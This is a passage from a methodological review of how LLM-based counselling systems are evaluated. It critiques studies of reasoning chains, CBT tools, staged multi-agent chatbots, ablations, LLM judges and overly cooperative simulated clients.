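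Sinha and colleagues tested three open models with 14 simulated clients for ten turns each, or 140 turns per model. To measure how far the procedure changed a model's behaviour, they devised the Protocol Leverage Force:

F = w × Δ² / (d(guided reply, usual replies) + ε)

Δ = d(baseline reply, client) − d(guided reply, client)

The software converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance *d* between two embeddings is small when the texts are similar. Δ is how much closer the guided reply is to the client's message than the model's ordinary reply is. The weight *w* reflects how strongly the model favoured its chosen strategy. The average embedding of the model's baseline replies represents the "usual replies", and *ε* is how far that average moves when the baseline prompt is paraphrased.

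The average scores were 1.18% for Gemma 3, 1.26% for Mistral and 1.34% for GPT-OSS. Sinha and colleagues conclude that guidance changes these models' responses slightly but cannot override their default behavior.

The metric can't support much of a conclusion about therapy, as an invented example shows. Suppose *w* is 0.9, the baseline reply is 0.50 from the client's message, and the guided reply is 0.40 from it. If the guided reply is also 0.40 from the usual replies and *ε* is 0.05, then

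F = 0.9 × 0.10² / 0.45 = 0.02, or 2%

If the guided reply were 0.60 from the client's message instead, Δ would be −0.10 and *F* would still be 2%, because squaring removes the minus sign. A reply could get the same score by moving towards the client's message or away from it. Sinha and colleagues report the direction separately, but it is weak evidence of quality. A reply that merely repeats "I'm a burden on other people" has a distance of zero from the client's message. If the baseline reply and the usual replies are both 0.50 away, that reply scores 0.9 × 0.50² / 0.55, or 41%.

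Good questions tend to move a reply further from the client's message. In the study, Socratic questions did this in two of the three models, compared with the baseline, while validating replies generally moved closer or stayed about as close. A question such as "What did your sister do when you asked for help?" introduces something new, which is often its purpose.

The percentages are also easy to misread as a share of the model's behaviour. Squaring makes small distances much smaller, so even a noticeable change can score only 1% or 2%. The study also gives no score for a skilled therapist for comparison. At most, *F* measures behavioural change, and Sinha and colleagues themselves say it does not measure therapeutic quality.

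They also conclude that all three models remained biased towards validation. The paper's own counts of the chosen strategies support this for only two of them:

| Model | Validation | Socratic questioning | Alternative perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 90 | 36 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30 | 109 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 115 | 25 | 0 |

Gemma 3 chose Socratic questioning on 109 of 140 turns (78%), but its replies may still have contained plenty of validation, since a Socratic reply can begin with a sympathetic sentence. Human reviewers saw strong validation in Gemma 3's replies slightly more often than strong questioning. In GPT-OSS's replies they saw questioning more often, although it had mostly chosen validation. The reviewers read only one conversation per model, so these figures are rough, but they are a good reason to count techniques in the replies instead of trusting the label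 in the chain.

The eight reviewers, a mix of academics, psychology students and people from industry, also judged the models' choices. At each turn they could keep the reply the model sent, prefer one of the other two candidates, or reject all three. They kept 57.5% of Gemma 3's replies, 47.5% of GPT-OSS's and 22.2% of Mistral's. But the reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa between 0.02 and 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so there was no shared answer for scoring the models' choices. Several candidates may have been equally acceptable, or the reviewers may have had different ideas of good therapy.

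A preliminary study in the same paper compared ordinary replies with those that followed one chain or three. Two LLM judges decided what percentage of replies were appropriate. These are the averages across four models:

| Judge | Ordinary reply | One chain | Three chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 49.8% | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.7% | 63.3% | 60.0% |

Both judges scored replies higher with reasoning than without, but writing three candidate chains was no better on average than writing one. Gemma 3 was the only model that both judges scored higher with three chains. The gain over ordinary replies is hard to attribute to reasoning, because the chains drew on the breakdown of the client and the clinical concepts, and the judges' rubric was based on the same CBT strategies. The comparison lacks a control model that receives all of that material but replies without writing a chain.

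### Chains built into training and into teams of agents

PsyLLM writes its chain and its reply as one continuous output. Hu and colleagues compared this joint approach with two alternatives. In few-shot prompting, a model without fine-tuning sees some example dialogues. In two-phase prompting, a model writes the reasoning in one step and the reply in another. An LLM judge scored all three:

| Measure (maximum) | Few-shot prompting | Two-phase prompting | PsyLLM |
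|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy and insight (2) | 0.244 | 0.592 | 1.059 |
| Support and autonomy (4) | 1.000 | 1.450 | 2.787 |
| Attunement and presence (3) | 0.268 | 0.669 | 2.012 |
| Safety and boundaries (1) | 0.649 | 0.698 | 0.988 |

Hu and colleagues take PsyLLM's lead over two-phase prompting as confirmation that generating the reasoning and reply together works better. But PsyLLM had also been fine-tuned, whereas the alternatives appear to rely on prompting alone, so the comparison combines the effect of joint generation with that of extensive training. To isolate joint generation, they could fine-tune a second model on the same data to write its reasoning and reply in separate steps. To test reasoning itself, they could fine-tune a third on the same replies with the reasoning removed. Their earlier ablation, which removed therapy guidance from the training data, can't replace this test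 because the model still reasoned before replying.

The scoring adds another problem because the judge saw the reasoning as well as the reply in each turn it scored. In one of PsyLLM's published examples, the reasoning mentions the need to "validate their feelings" and the client's desire for connection. A judge scoring empathy could easily give credit for those words, even though the rubric limits the assessment to the counsellor's response. Rescoring the replies without the reasoning would be simple.

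Du and colleagues compared EFT-CoT, the chain of eight agents for emotion-focused therapy, with a roughly generic control. This was a single agent that received the therapy's principles in its prompt and reasoned in three steps: emotion, needs, then an empathic reply. Over 180 requests for help, three LLM judges gave the eight agents an average of 4.91 out of 5 and the single agent 3.44. Both systems used the model DeepSeek-chat, but the eight agents used far more calls and text, so the test can't separate the effect of their therapeutic content from that of the additional computation.

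The largest gap, 4.80 against 2.46, was in somatic awareness. To earn full marks on this measure, a reply needs a highly specific bodily metaphor, such as comparing the client's state to a rusty gear. One of the eight agents exists to produce bodily metaphors, and the last agent must include one in the reply. The other measures also closely match the agents' jobs. A person-centred therapist who reflected the client's feelings well in plain words would score badly on this rubric. One of the three judges was DeepSeek-chat itself.

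Du and colleagues then removed parts of the chain, which averaged 4.82 in this test when complete. Each removal lowered the scores by this many points:

| Measure | Bodily cues removed | Beliefs and needs removed | New narrative removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somatic awareness | 1.06 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Emotional hierarchy | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Adaptive insight | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Needs analysis | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
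| Narrative restructuring | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

They argue that each removal did the most damage where theory predicts it. The evidence is fairly convincing for bodily cues, whose removal lowered somatic awareness by 1.06 and the other measures by 0.68 to 0.79. It is much less convincing for the new narrative, whose removal lowered narrative restructuring by 0.59 but also lowered three unrelated measures by 0.55 or 0.56. A decline this even suggests a general cause, such as shorter replies or a final agent missing some of its expected input. Replacing each agent's output with neutral text of equal length, or with the same agent's output for another client, would test this.

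Du and colleagues' fine-tuned model shows that a model can produce highly rated replies in this style without writing out the steps each time, which makes the chain look less necessary. It learned only from the agents' finished replies and averaged 4.87 out of 5 on a general counselling rubric, compared with 2.74 for the same model before fine-tuning. The eight agents' 4.91 came from a different rubric, so it can't be compared with the 4.87.

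### Does the reply depend on the reasoning?

Suppose a model writes in its reasoning chain that the client feels ashamed, then responds gently to that shame in its reply. The written reasoning may not have shaped the reply, because the model also had the client's message and might have responded to the shame anyway. *Reading Between the Dots* notes a growing body of evidence that written chains can fail to reflect what drives a model's behaviour.

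Well-written reasoning doesn't prove that the model used it to write the reply. Hu and colleagues had five psychology graduate students rate PsyLLM's reasoning, and it earned 96% of the available marks, so it looks like good clinical thinking. Hu and colleagues had also removed training examples in which the reasoning didn't match the reply. That may have taught the model to use its reasoning, or only to write reasoning and replies that agree.

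If replies improve when reasoning is switched on, the procedure as a whole helped. To show that the content of the reasoning chain mattered, researchers need to change its text and see whether the reply changes. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) does this for questions with known answers. It removes the chain, deletes the correct answer from it, or shuffles or replaces its words, then measures the model's accuracy. According to its full title, reasoning models can extract answers from "sparse, order-shuffling" chains. A neat sequence of steps may therefore matter less than a few useful words somewhere in the text.

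Counselling researchers can edit one decision in the reasoning chain at a time. Suppose 200 chains recommend asking what happened with a family member, and 82% of the replies do ask. The researchers delete that recommendation from each chain and have the model rewrite the replies. If 79% still ask, the recommendation probably had little effect. They then replace it with a recommendation to reassure the client. If only 35% now ask, the model clearly can follow its chain, even though it usually asks without the recommendation. It's worth running both tests, because the deletion alone wouldn't show that the model can follow its chain.

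MIThinker makes such edits easy because a separate model writes the thoughts and passes them to the model that replies. Yang and colleagues used a simple version of the test to prepare their training data. For each real counsellor's reply, GPT-4o wrote one reply with a candidate thought and one without. The researchers kept the thought only if it brought GPT-4o's reply closer in meaning to the counsellor's. This is direct evidence that the thoughts could influence replies, but weaker evidence that they contain good reasoning, because the model that wrote them had already seen the counsellor's reply and could have included part of it.

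Developers can't edit a commercial model's built-in reasoning when it is hidden. They can switch it off and supply a visible chain instead, but the result then applies only to the visible chain.

An edited chain can also change a reply without making it better or worse for the client, so after each edit researchers should have judges score the replies without seeing the chains. If correct chains lead to better replies than borrowed chains, altered chains or no chain, the analysis is probably helping. If all the chains do equally well, the developer could use a shorter one, and a clinical supervisor should be wary of reading the chain as an explanation of the system's reply.

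## Testing therapeutic structure given as text, tools or enforced stages

A developer can paste a full page of CBT instructions into the system prompt, turn each technique into a tool that the model calls before it replies, or have the software release one stage of the treatment at a time. The developer can also fine-tune the model on conversations that follow the instructions. If a staged CBT system outperforms an empathetic prompt, the improvement may come from the CBT instructions or from the staging.

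A developer can separate the effect of CBT content from the effect of staging by testing four conditions. The CBT instructions are run once as a single prompt and once in stages, and so are general supportive instructions such as "find out what happened" and "ask what would help". If staged CBT beats staged support, the CBT content adds something. Staging helps even without instructions from a specific therapy if staged support beats the single-prompt version.

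### One script delivered in different ways

Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, came close to holding the content constant. Fifteen research associates with degrees in clinical or health psychology wrote a branching script of more than 1,800 lines for conversations about physical activity, based on motivational interviewing and CBT. Forty-three people then tried four chatbots and rated each out of 5:

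| How the chatbot received the script | Scripted questions it asked | Empathy | Resemblance to motivational interviewing | Motivation to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no LLM | 98.8% | 2.53 | 3.13 | 2.86 |
| Fine-tuning | 70.2% | 2.94 | 3.31 | 3.00 |
| Turn-by-turn prompting | 96.4% | 3.07 | 3.74 | 3.42 |
| No script, only the therapy and topic named | 12.6% | 2.99 | 3.13 | 3.00 |

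The rule-based chatbot and the prompted one asked nearly all the same questions, but participants rated the prompted one reliably higher on five of eight measures. They also rated it higher than the fine-tuned version on four. Ratings of the therapeutic alliance did not differ reliably.

People rated the fine-tuned chatbot about the same as the one without a script, so a developer who tested only the fine-tuned version might decide the expert script was a waste of money. The same script looks worthwhile with turn-by-turn prompting. The share of scripted questions is of little use for judging the fourth chatbot, which was never given those questions.

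In Sun and colleagues' best method, which they call prompting, software tracked the place in the script and gave the model only the branches allowed next. This is closer to enforced stages than to structure given as text. They did not test the obvious, simpler alternative of pasting the relevant part of the script into the prompt and letting the model follow it without the software.

### Therapy content as text in the prompt

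Adding therapeutic text to a prompt doesn't reliably improve a model's responses. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk mental health conversations, compared a therapeutic prompt with the default one in 61 pairs, each with the same model and reasoning setting. The therapeutic prompt raised the score for handling risk in 24 pairs and lowered it in 37. The average change was +0.11 points, but one pair, using IBM's small Granite 4.0 H Micro, gained 17.91 points. Without that pair, the average would be about −0.19.

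Prompt length may be part of the problem. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) cites evidence that models follow instructions less well as the number of instructions grows, particularly when the relevant one is in the middle of the prompt. The study's chatbot therefore receives only the instructions for the current phase of its programme, and a separate call to the model checks the client's progress. A developer can test this reasoning by giving the same model the instructions for all the phases at once.

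The text itself is also worth ablating. *ODRA* (2026), a method for generating CBT sessions with resistant patients, removed one part of its attitudinal prompts at a time: general rules, prohibitions, calibration rules and examples. Scores for CBT competence were about the same without the examples. A developer who found the same in a counselling prompt could shorten it by deleting the examples.

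### Ten therapeutic moves, written down or offered as tools

Modern LLMs can call tools, which are functions such as a web search that the model invokes while preparing a reply. Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), in *Move by Move*, used this ability to deliver therapeutic techniques. With clinical psychologists, they defined ten "moves" that a therapist can make:

- inquiry, or asking for information
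- shared understanding, which includes reflecting and validating
- interpretation
- challenge
- psychoeducation, such as explaining how avoidance keeps fear going
- goal setting
- action planning
- skill building
- supporting change
- process alignment, or checking how the therapy itself is going

Five other psychologists then labelled the therapist's turns in 55 conversations, 19 of them human sessions of CBT and related therapies. Their agreement on the human sessions was moderate, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Alpha was 0.71 for inquiry but only 0.19 for supporting change, so results for supporting change are unreliable. An LLM classifier that agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with each other labelled the rest of the data.

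Baldo and colleagues tested three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in two settings. In one, the model read a human session up to some point and wrote the therapist's next turn. In the other, it led a whole session with a simulated client. These are the average percentages of turns that contained each move:

| Move | Human clinicians | Models continuing human sessions | The same, with tools | Models leading sessions | The same, with tools |
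|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 27.4 | 64.4 | 44.1 | 46.0 | 43.2 |
| Shared understanding | 56.6 | 18.2 | 36.4 | 44.8 | 49.4 |
| Interpretation | 3.4 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Skill building | 8.3 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Psychoeducation | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

Without tools, the models asked questions far more often than the clinicians did. In one example, a client had already described a divorce and the depression and anxiety that followed. The clinician proposed starting with those feelings, while most of the models' replies asked for more detail.

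Some of this excess may come from the instructions. The system prompt limited every reply to two sentences, told the model to do one thing per turn (ask, reflect or propose a focus), and said that a single question was acceptable. The clinicians were speaking aloud without these limits. The classifier's instructions count even a lone "okay" as shared understanding, so a therapist who says "Okay. And what happened then?" gets credit for shared understanding and inquiry, while a model that skips the "okay" gets credit only for inquiry. Running the models without the length and one-thing rules would show how much of the excess remains.

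Skill building nearly matched the human rate when models continued human sessions but almost disappeared when the same models led. Baldo and colleagues explain that the models carry on an exercise that a clinician has started but seldom start one themselves. As in Chiu and colleagues' test with real sessions, even a plain baseline can copy some structure from a human transcript.

**Tools against text.** To compare the two forms of delivery, Baldo and colleagues put the tools' descriptions of the moves into the system prompt of a third condition. They then measured how far each model's mix of moves was from the clinicians', as an average gap in percentage points:

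| Model | No moves | Moves in the prompt | Moves as tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.49 | 9.17 | 7.53 |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.75 | 4.59 | 2.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.26 | 8.07 | 2.18 |
| Average | 7.83 | 7.28 | 4.18 |

Tools cut the average gap by 47%, while the written descriptions cut it by 7%. A developer who tested only the descriptions might have concluded that the ten moves were useless.

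Tools also brought individual turns closer to the clinicians' choices. Baldo and colleagues sampled up to four replies at each point and checked whether at least one made a move that the psychologists had identified in the clinician's turn. With four samples, tools raised the success rate from 55% to 63% when a majority of the psychologists had to agree on the move, and from 66% to 73% when only one had to identify it. Across all sample sizes, the gain was 7 to 9 percentage points. The text-only condition fell between the other two.

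This is good evidence that delivery matters, but the tools supplied more than the prompt condition, which contained only descriptions of the moves. The model had to call at least one tool before every reply, so it had to commit to a move. It also had to fill in a field, such as a short summary of what the client had expressed for the shared understanding move, which is a small reasoning chain. Each tool then returned advice on how to write the reply, such as asking one question at a time and tying it to a specific moment.

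Three more conditions would separate these differences:

| Added condition | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Moves and the returned advice, all in the prompt | Whether the extra advice produced the gain |
| Moves in the prompt, with an instruction to name one and fill in its field before each reply | Whether having to choose and summarise is enough without tools |
| Tools that return only "noted" | Whether tool calls help without the advice |

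The tools also had much less effect when the models led the session. With the tools, inquiry fell by 20 points when the models continued human sessions but by only 3 when they led. Averaged over the ten moves, the tools closed about 47% of the gap to the clinicians when the models continued human sessions and 17% when they led. The 17% is rough because the simulated clients were different people from those in the human sessions, but it is relevant to deployment, where a system has to lead.

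Baldo and colleagues did not measure outcomes, so none of this shows that the tools help clients. They also warn that matching clinicians' moves does not certify competence or safety. Their human sessions came from a published collection that includes training demonstrations, and what suits spoken therapy may not suit text. A model can also use the right mix of moves at the wrong moments. If a client types "I'm a burden on other people", asking about suicidal thoughts may be the best response, even though it counts as inquiry and moves the model further from the clinicians' average.

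### A staged system with several extra parts

*Structure Matters* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues, 2026) tested enforced stages with people. Its chatbots used the Self-Attachment Technique, a self-administered therapy in which people imagine caring for their childhood selves. The researchers randomly assigned 66 Farsi speakers to one of three versions, all built on GPT-4o, for eight days.

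The staged version divided the conversation into 12 states, from greeting to closing, and assigned different agents to different stages. An LLM judged whether the user had said enough to move on. The single-agent version had the same therapy knowledge and prompts, joined into one long prompt. The unguided version had a minimal prompt with no therapy content, so it is roughly an empathetic-prompt baseline.

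Afterwards, participants rated their chatbot out of 5:

| Rating | Staged | Single agent | Unguided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 3.96 | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Empathy | 3.73 | 3.44 | 3.90 |
| Trust | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| Memory of past conversations | 3.68 | 3.35 | 3.26 |
| Satisfaction | 3.64 | 3.35 | 3.47 |
| Ease of use | 4.00 | 3.83 | 3.79 |

Only naturalness differed reliably, with a p-value of 0.0018, or 0.013 after multiplying by seven to correct for the seven ratings in the main analysis. The unguided version had the highest average empathy rating, but the difference could easily be chance. With about 22 people per group, the study could have missed sizeable differences on the other ratings. The averages and effect sizes are also consistent with 64 respondents, with two missing from the unguided group, which matters a little in a study this small.

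The staged version scored about 0.9 points higher than the single agent on naturalness, which is a large advantage. The two also differed in at least four ways besides structure, although Elahimanesh and colleagues conclude that they "isolated structural effects" by holding content constant.

It had a long-term memory, which summarised the user's feelings and circumstances every three messages. It chose and rewrote exercises to suit the user's current state, while the single agent followed a fixed schedule. It required at least two user messages in some stages and four in another before moving on. Its messages averaged 230 characters, compared with 409 for the single agent and 635 for the unguided version.

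Message length is one possible explanation, because a chatbot that sends a few short lines feels more like a person texting than one that sends an essay. The staged version sent each participant about 21 messages over the eight days, compared with 15 and 10 for the others, yet wrote the least text in total. The higher message count is weak evidence of engagement, because the minimum-message rules forced some of those exchanges.

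Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the single agent's messages were about a third shorter than the unguided version's and people did not find them more natural. The therapy content may have made the single agent sound stiffer, cancelling the benefit of brevity, or length may matter only below some threshold.

Elahimanesh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the result to a specific component. They explain that a system with several agents needs a shared memory, so they could not build the staged version without one. That is a fair reason not to remove the memory, but they could have added the same memory to the single agent. These conditions would separate the main explanations:

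| Added condition | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Single agent with the same memory | Remembering the user made the chatbot seem natural |
| Single agent with the same exercise selection | Tailored exercises did |
| Single agent with messages of about 230 characters | Short messages did |
| Single agent that receives one stage's instructions at a time | Stages help, with or without separate agents |
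| Staged version without minimum-message rules | The extra exchanges did |
| Staged version with general supportive instructions | Stages help whatever the therapy |
| Unguided version with messages of about 230 characters | A brief general chatbot would do as well |

Recruiting seven more groups would be expensive. If the researchers could add only one, the most useful would be a single agent with the memory, exercise selection and length limit. If the staged version still performed better, that would suggest the stages and separate agents were responsible. If there were no gap, a developer could drop the 12 states and keep the simpler system. The researchers could first screen the other conditions with simulated clients, although these may rate the naturalness of a conversation differently from people.

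### Removing a case formulation

CBT therapists sometimes draw a case formulation as a cognitive conceptualization diagram, which links a situation to the client's thoughts, feelings, behaviour, beliefs and history. For the client who feels like a burden, it might connect a sister's offer of a lift to the thought "I'm putting her out", the decision to refuse, and the belief that they are worthless.

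*CCD-CBT* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) built such a diagram into a system with two agents on the counsellor's side. A control agent updates the diagram as the client talks, tracks the session's phase and chooses the next strategy. A therapist agent writes the reply. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for both jobs on 4,500 synthetic sessions.

For the ablation, they removed the control agent, then the training as well. GPT-4o-mini played 150 clients, made from 50 profiles with three attitudes each, and also scored the sessions on six skills from 1 to 6:

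| Skill | Full system | Control agent removed | Training also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 4.90 | 4.71 | 4.42 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 4.69 | 4.51 | 4.35 |
| Collaboration | 4.87 | 4.71 | 4.54 |
| Guided discovery | 4.74 | 4.63 | 4.34 |
| Focus | 4.57 | 4.47 | 4.34 |
| Strategy | 4.36 | 4.23 | 4.11 |

Removing the control agent lowered scores by 0.10 to 0.19 points per skill, or 0.15 on average. Removing the training lowered them by another 0.19. Liu and colleagues call both components indispensable, but these differences seem too small to support that. The control agent's contribution is about half of the 0.3 points that the developer in the earlier example required, on a slightly longer scale.

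The 0.15 difference may also be due to chance; the paper reports neither the spread of these scores nor a significance test. If the standard deviation of the average score between sessions were 0.5, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.06, and 0.15 would probably be a real effect. If it were 1, the standard error would be about 0.12, and 0.15 might well be noise. Both calculations treat the 150 sessions as independent, although each profile appears three times.

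Removing the diagram lowered scores by an average of 0.11 for the CBT-specific skills (guided discovery, focus and strategy) and 0.18 for the three general skills. Liu and colleagues write that the CBT-specific skills dropped most, but this pattern does not support their explanation. A module that mainly helped the model stay coherent and follow what the client had said could produce the same pattern without improving the model's CBT. They also report a 0.25-point gap in guided discovery between the full system and the untrained model, but their table shows 0.40.

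The ablation removes the control agent, so the therapist agent loses the diagram, the suggested strategy for each turn, phase tracking and the computation that produced them. Giving the therapist agent only the strategy, or a diagram made for another client, would show whether the formulation itself contributed.

The version without the control agent or the training is labelled "w/o CBT" in the paper, but its prompt tells the model to use "professional CBT skills", so the study can't show how the system compares with an empathetic prompt.

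The scoring also favours the trained versions. Liu and colleagues kept only synthetic sessions that an LLM had scored at least 4 on the same six skills, so the model learned from examples that this kind of judge rates highly. They repeated part of the evaluation with a different judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and their system still came first on the CBT skills. But that check compared the full system with two rival models and did not cover the ablation.

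Some of the same researchers later trained a small adviser model to maintain a formulation and pass written guidance to a separate counselling model at every turn (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026, *CCDWIKI*). The counselling model needs no retraining. On the same six skills, guidance raised the average score of GLM4-9B by 0.84 points and InternLM3-8B by 0.52, but GPT-5.4 gained only 0.05 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not improve. DeepSeek's score rose by 0.35 for guided discovery and fell by 0.60 for collaboration.

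Large models may already produce a formulation without an adviser. The adviser had only 4 billion parameters, so its guidance may also have added little for much larger models. It may not explain all of the gains for the two small models either, because the baseline had an empty system prompt, whereas the guided condition included a short instruction to act as a CBT therapist. GLM4-9B improved most on keeping a CBT focus, by 2.01 points, and that instruction might have produced much of the improvement.

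Zhang and colleagues also report an ablation of the adviser's two parts, but they label the key rows "candidate values awaiting experimental confirmation". Those figures are not evidence yet. A more informative test would give both conditions the same CBT instruction and add a third condition in which GPT-5.4 writes its own formulation before replying. If the third condition did no better than GPT-5.4 with the instruction alone, a weak adviser could no longer explain the lack of benefit.

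## Choosing clients, session numbers and the analysis

A case formulation, a change of therapy or a staged programme can only help if the client's later messages depend on what the counsellor said earlier. The choice of client therefore limits which components a study can test. Developers have four main options:

| Client | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages | How each condition answers exactly the same words | Anything that depends on the client's next answer |
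| Continuations of human transcripts | What the system does at a realistic point in a session | Whether the system could have brought the session to that point |
| Simulated clients | How stages, memory and changes of therapy work over whole sessions | Whether people would react in the same way |
| Volunteers | How people react | Small differences, unless a great many people take part |

Single messages take little effort to run and suit a first test of a reasoning chain or a safety instruction, but they can't test a router that reviews its choice after each session. *SimulatorArena* (2025), a benchmark of simulated users, notes that scoring single replies to a human-written history fails to capture performance over a conversation. Writing all the client's messages in advance doesn't help much, because the client would answer "When did that last go through your mind?" with whatever came next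 in the script. Human transcripts also give the baseline some of the therapist's structure, as in Baldo and colleagues' experiments.

Simulated clients are the usual choice for whole sessions. Wang and colleagues, who built ClientCAST, point out that actors are expensive, may suffer from imitating symptoms for long periods, and behave differently from one session to the next. *TherapyGym* (2026) lists further problems with recruiting people in distress: managing risk, obtaining consent and repeatedly exposing patients to weak models.

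*TherapyGym* fixes its sessions at ten turns, roughly 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy. That is enough for many CBT skills, but a system that spends its first eight turns on assessment would look ineffective. The developer should run a few pilot sessions to see when the component under test usually becomes active, then set a limit well beyond that point for every condition.

### Clients who agree too easily

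Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, show how much an agreeable client can hide about a counsellor's quality. They tested three AI counsellors on simulated smokers, using 83 profiles drawn from real smokers' conversations with a chatbot. The first counsellor was instructed to persuade and confront, which goes against motivational interviewing. The second had a standard motivational interviewing prompt, and the third had the same prompt plus live information about the client's state.

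Each counsellor met two versions of every client. The ordinary version had its full profile from the start. The staged version, Evoke-Sim, had to voice reasons for and against quitting, then lean towards change, before it would commit to anything. Software released at most one new fact per turn, and only if the counsellor asked for it. It also ended the session if the counsellor kept pressing for commitment too early. An LLM judge rated the quality of the motivational interviewing from 1 to 5:

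| Counsellor | Ordinary clients who committed to change | Staged clients who committed | Quality with ordinary clients | Quality with staged clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 89% | 0% | 2.19 | 1.05 |
| Standard prompt | 94% | 23% | 4.70 | 3.81 |
| Standard prompt with client information | 100% | 99% | 4.44 | 4.37 |

The ordinary clients committed to change in 89% of their sessions with a counsellor designed to use the method badly. Which of the other two counsellors got the higher quality rating also depended on the choice of client.

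This is strong evidence that ordinary simulated clients can be too easy, but weaker evidence that the staged clients are accurate. Evoke-Sim's rules force the client to refuse or argue when the counsellor confronts them, so the 0% partly reflects those rules. The winning counsellor worked from the same signals that controlled the client, which gave it an advantage. GPT-5.2 also played every role. The staged clients still invented facts in 47% of their turns, compared with 55% for ordinary simulated clients and 7% for real smokers.

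A cooperative client can also create a false difference between two systems. Suppose a CBT system asks the client who feels like a burden for evidence against that thought. An agreeable client model supplies some and reports feeling better. A person-centred system that reflects the feeling doesn't prompt the model to do either, so its transcript shows less progress. The gap may come entirely from the client model's tendency to go along with whatever the counsellor proposes.

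Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, trace this habit to the training that makes chat models agreeable. They add that public counselling datasets contain little resistance, partly because curators remove difficult exchanges to protect privacy. Resistance here means avoiding or limiting disclosure to a counsellor because it is uncomfortable. Clients may argue or change the subject, but they may also agree superficially, which is easy to mistake for cooperation. Instructions in the client profile may not be enough to produce resistance. Wang and colleagues found that simulated clients generally kept to their assigned problems and symptoms, but resistance to the therapist was among the traits they reproduced least consistently.

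*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with people more directly, in customer service. In the study, 451 people carried out 165 tasks that simulated users normally perform, such as booking a flight through an AI agent. The simulated users were more cooperative than people, gave complete information sooner and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. The best of 31 simulators scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically. The gap could well be wider in counselling, which involves more emotion and has no fixed goal.

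People need to check whether simulated clients are realistic. *PatientAct* (2026), which tests simulated therapy clients, found that an LLM judge and human judges ranked them differently. Steenstra and colleagues asked nine people with experience or knowledge of treating substance use to rate their simulated patients. The ratings were above the midpoint on every dimension, but one participant compared a patient's dialogue to "a dramatic Disney movie" and another saw the two AIs get stuck in a loop of metaphors.

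### Nineteen counsellors and thirty resistant clients

In *When Clients Stop Following*, Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 19 AI counsellors with cooperative and resistant clients. Four were general-purpose models prompted to act as counsellors, eleven were existing counselling models, and four were versions of their own system, STREAMS, in which one model picks a strategy and another writes the reply.

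Their simulator, CARS, gives each resistant client a cognitive conceptualization diagram. After each counsellor message, the client model checks whether the topic touches one of the beliefs in the diagram. If it does, and the counsellor's approach confirms what the client already fears, the client becomes defensive or evasive. A client who believes "people only pretend to care" might therefore shut down after a formulaic expression of sympathy. All 19 counsellors were tested on the same 30 resistant profiles.

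This table shows an LLM judge's scores for CBT skill and the share of client turns with open resistance, for seven of the counsellors. The scores with cooperative clients are the paper's scores with resistant clients plus its reported differences, assuming that a positive difference means a higher score with cooperative clients.

| Counsellor | Skill, cooperative clients | Skill, resistant clients | Resistance, cooperative clients | Resistance, resistant clients |
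|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.52 | 9.33 | 11% | 26% |
| Gemini-3.1 | 7.62 | 8.60 | 11% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 7.13 | 8.33 | 12% | 43% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 7.44 | 7.86 | 10% | 52% |
| SoulChat2 | 7.06 | 5.39 | 12% | 23% |
| CAMEL | 6.20 | 4.70 | 18% | 43% |
| STREAMS-RG | 9.75 | 8.94 | 3% | 19% |

All four general-purpose models scored higher with resistant clients than with cooperative ones. STREAMS-RG, the version that uses GPT-5.4 to write its replies, scored higher than GPT-5.4 with cooperative clients but lower with resistant ones. A study with only one kind of client would not have shown this reversal.

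Qin and colleagues attribute the general-purpose models' high scores to avoidance. When clients resisted, these models relied mostly on explaining psychology and asking for information. If a client says "Talking about my sister won't help", such a model might explain how stress works and ask about sleep. The client cooperates and the conversation gets a high score for going smoothly, although it never returns to the sister.

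That is plausible, but the same data could reflect tact, since a good counsellor often avoids provoking a defensive client. With resistant clients, GPT-5.4 scored highest of all 19 on the paper's measure of responsiveness, which gives more weight to replies after unexpected client turns. Qin and colleagues argue that the model used its responsiveness to defuse resistance instead of working through it. Clinicians could settle the matter by reading the transcripts, but the four CBT practitioners in the study rated only SoulChat2, another counselling model and the four versions of STREAMS. They ranked STREAMS-RG first, and it also had the highest automatic skill score of those six. The paper presents the practitioners' ratings as contradicting the automatic rankings, but they can't show that the judge overrated the general-purpose models, because the practitioners didn't rate those models.

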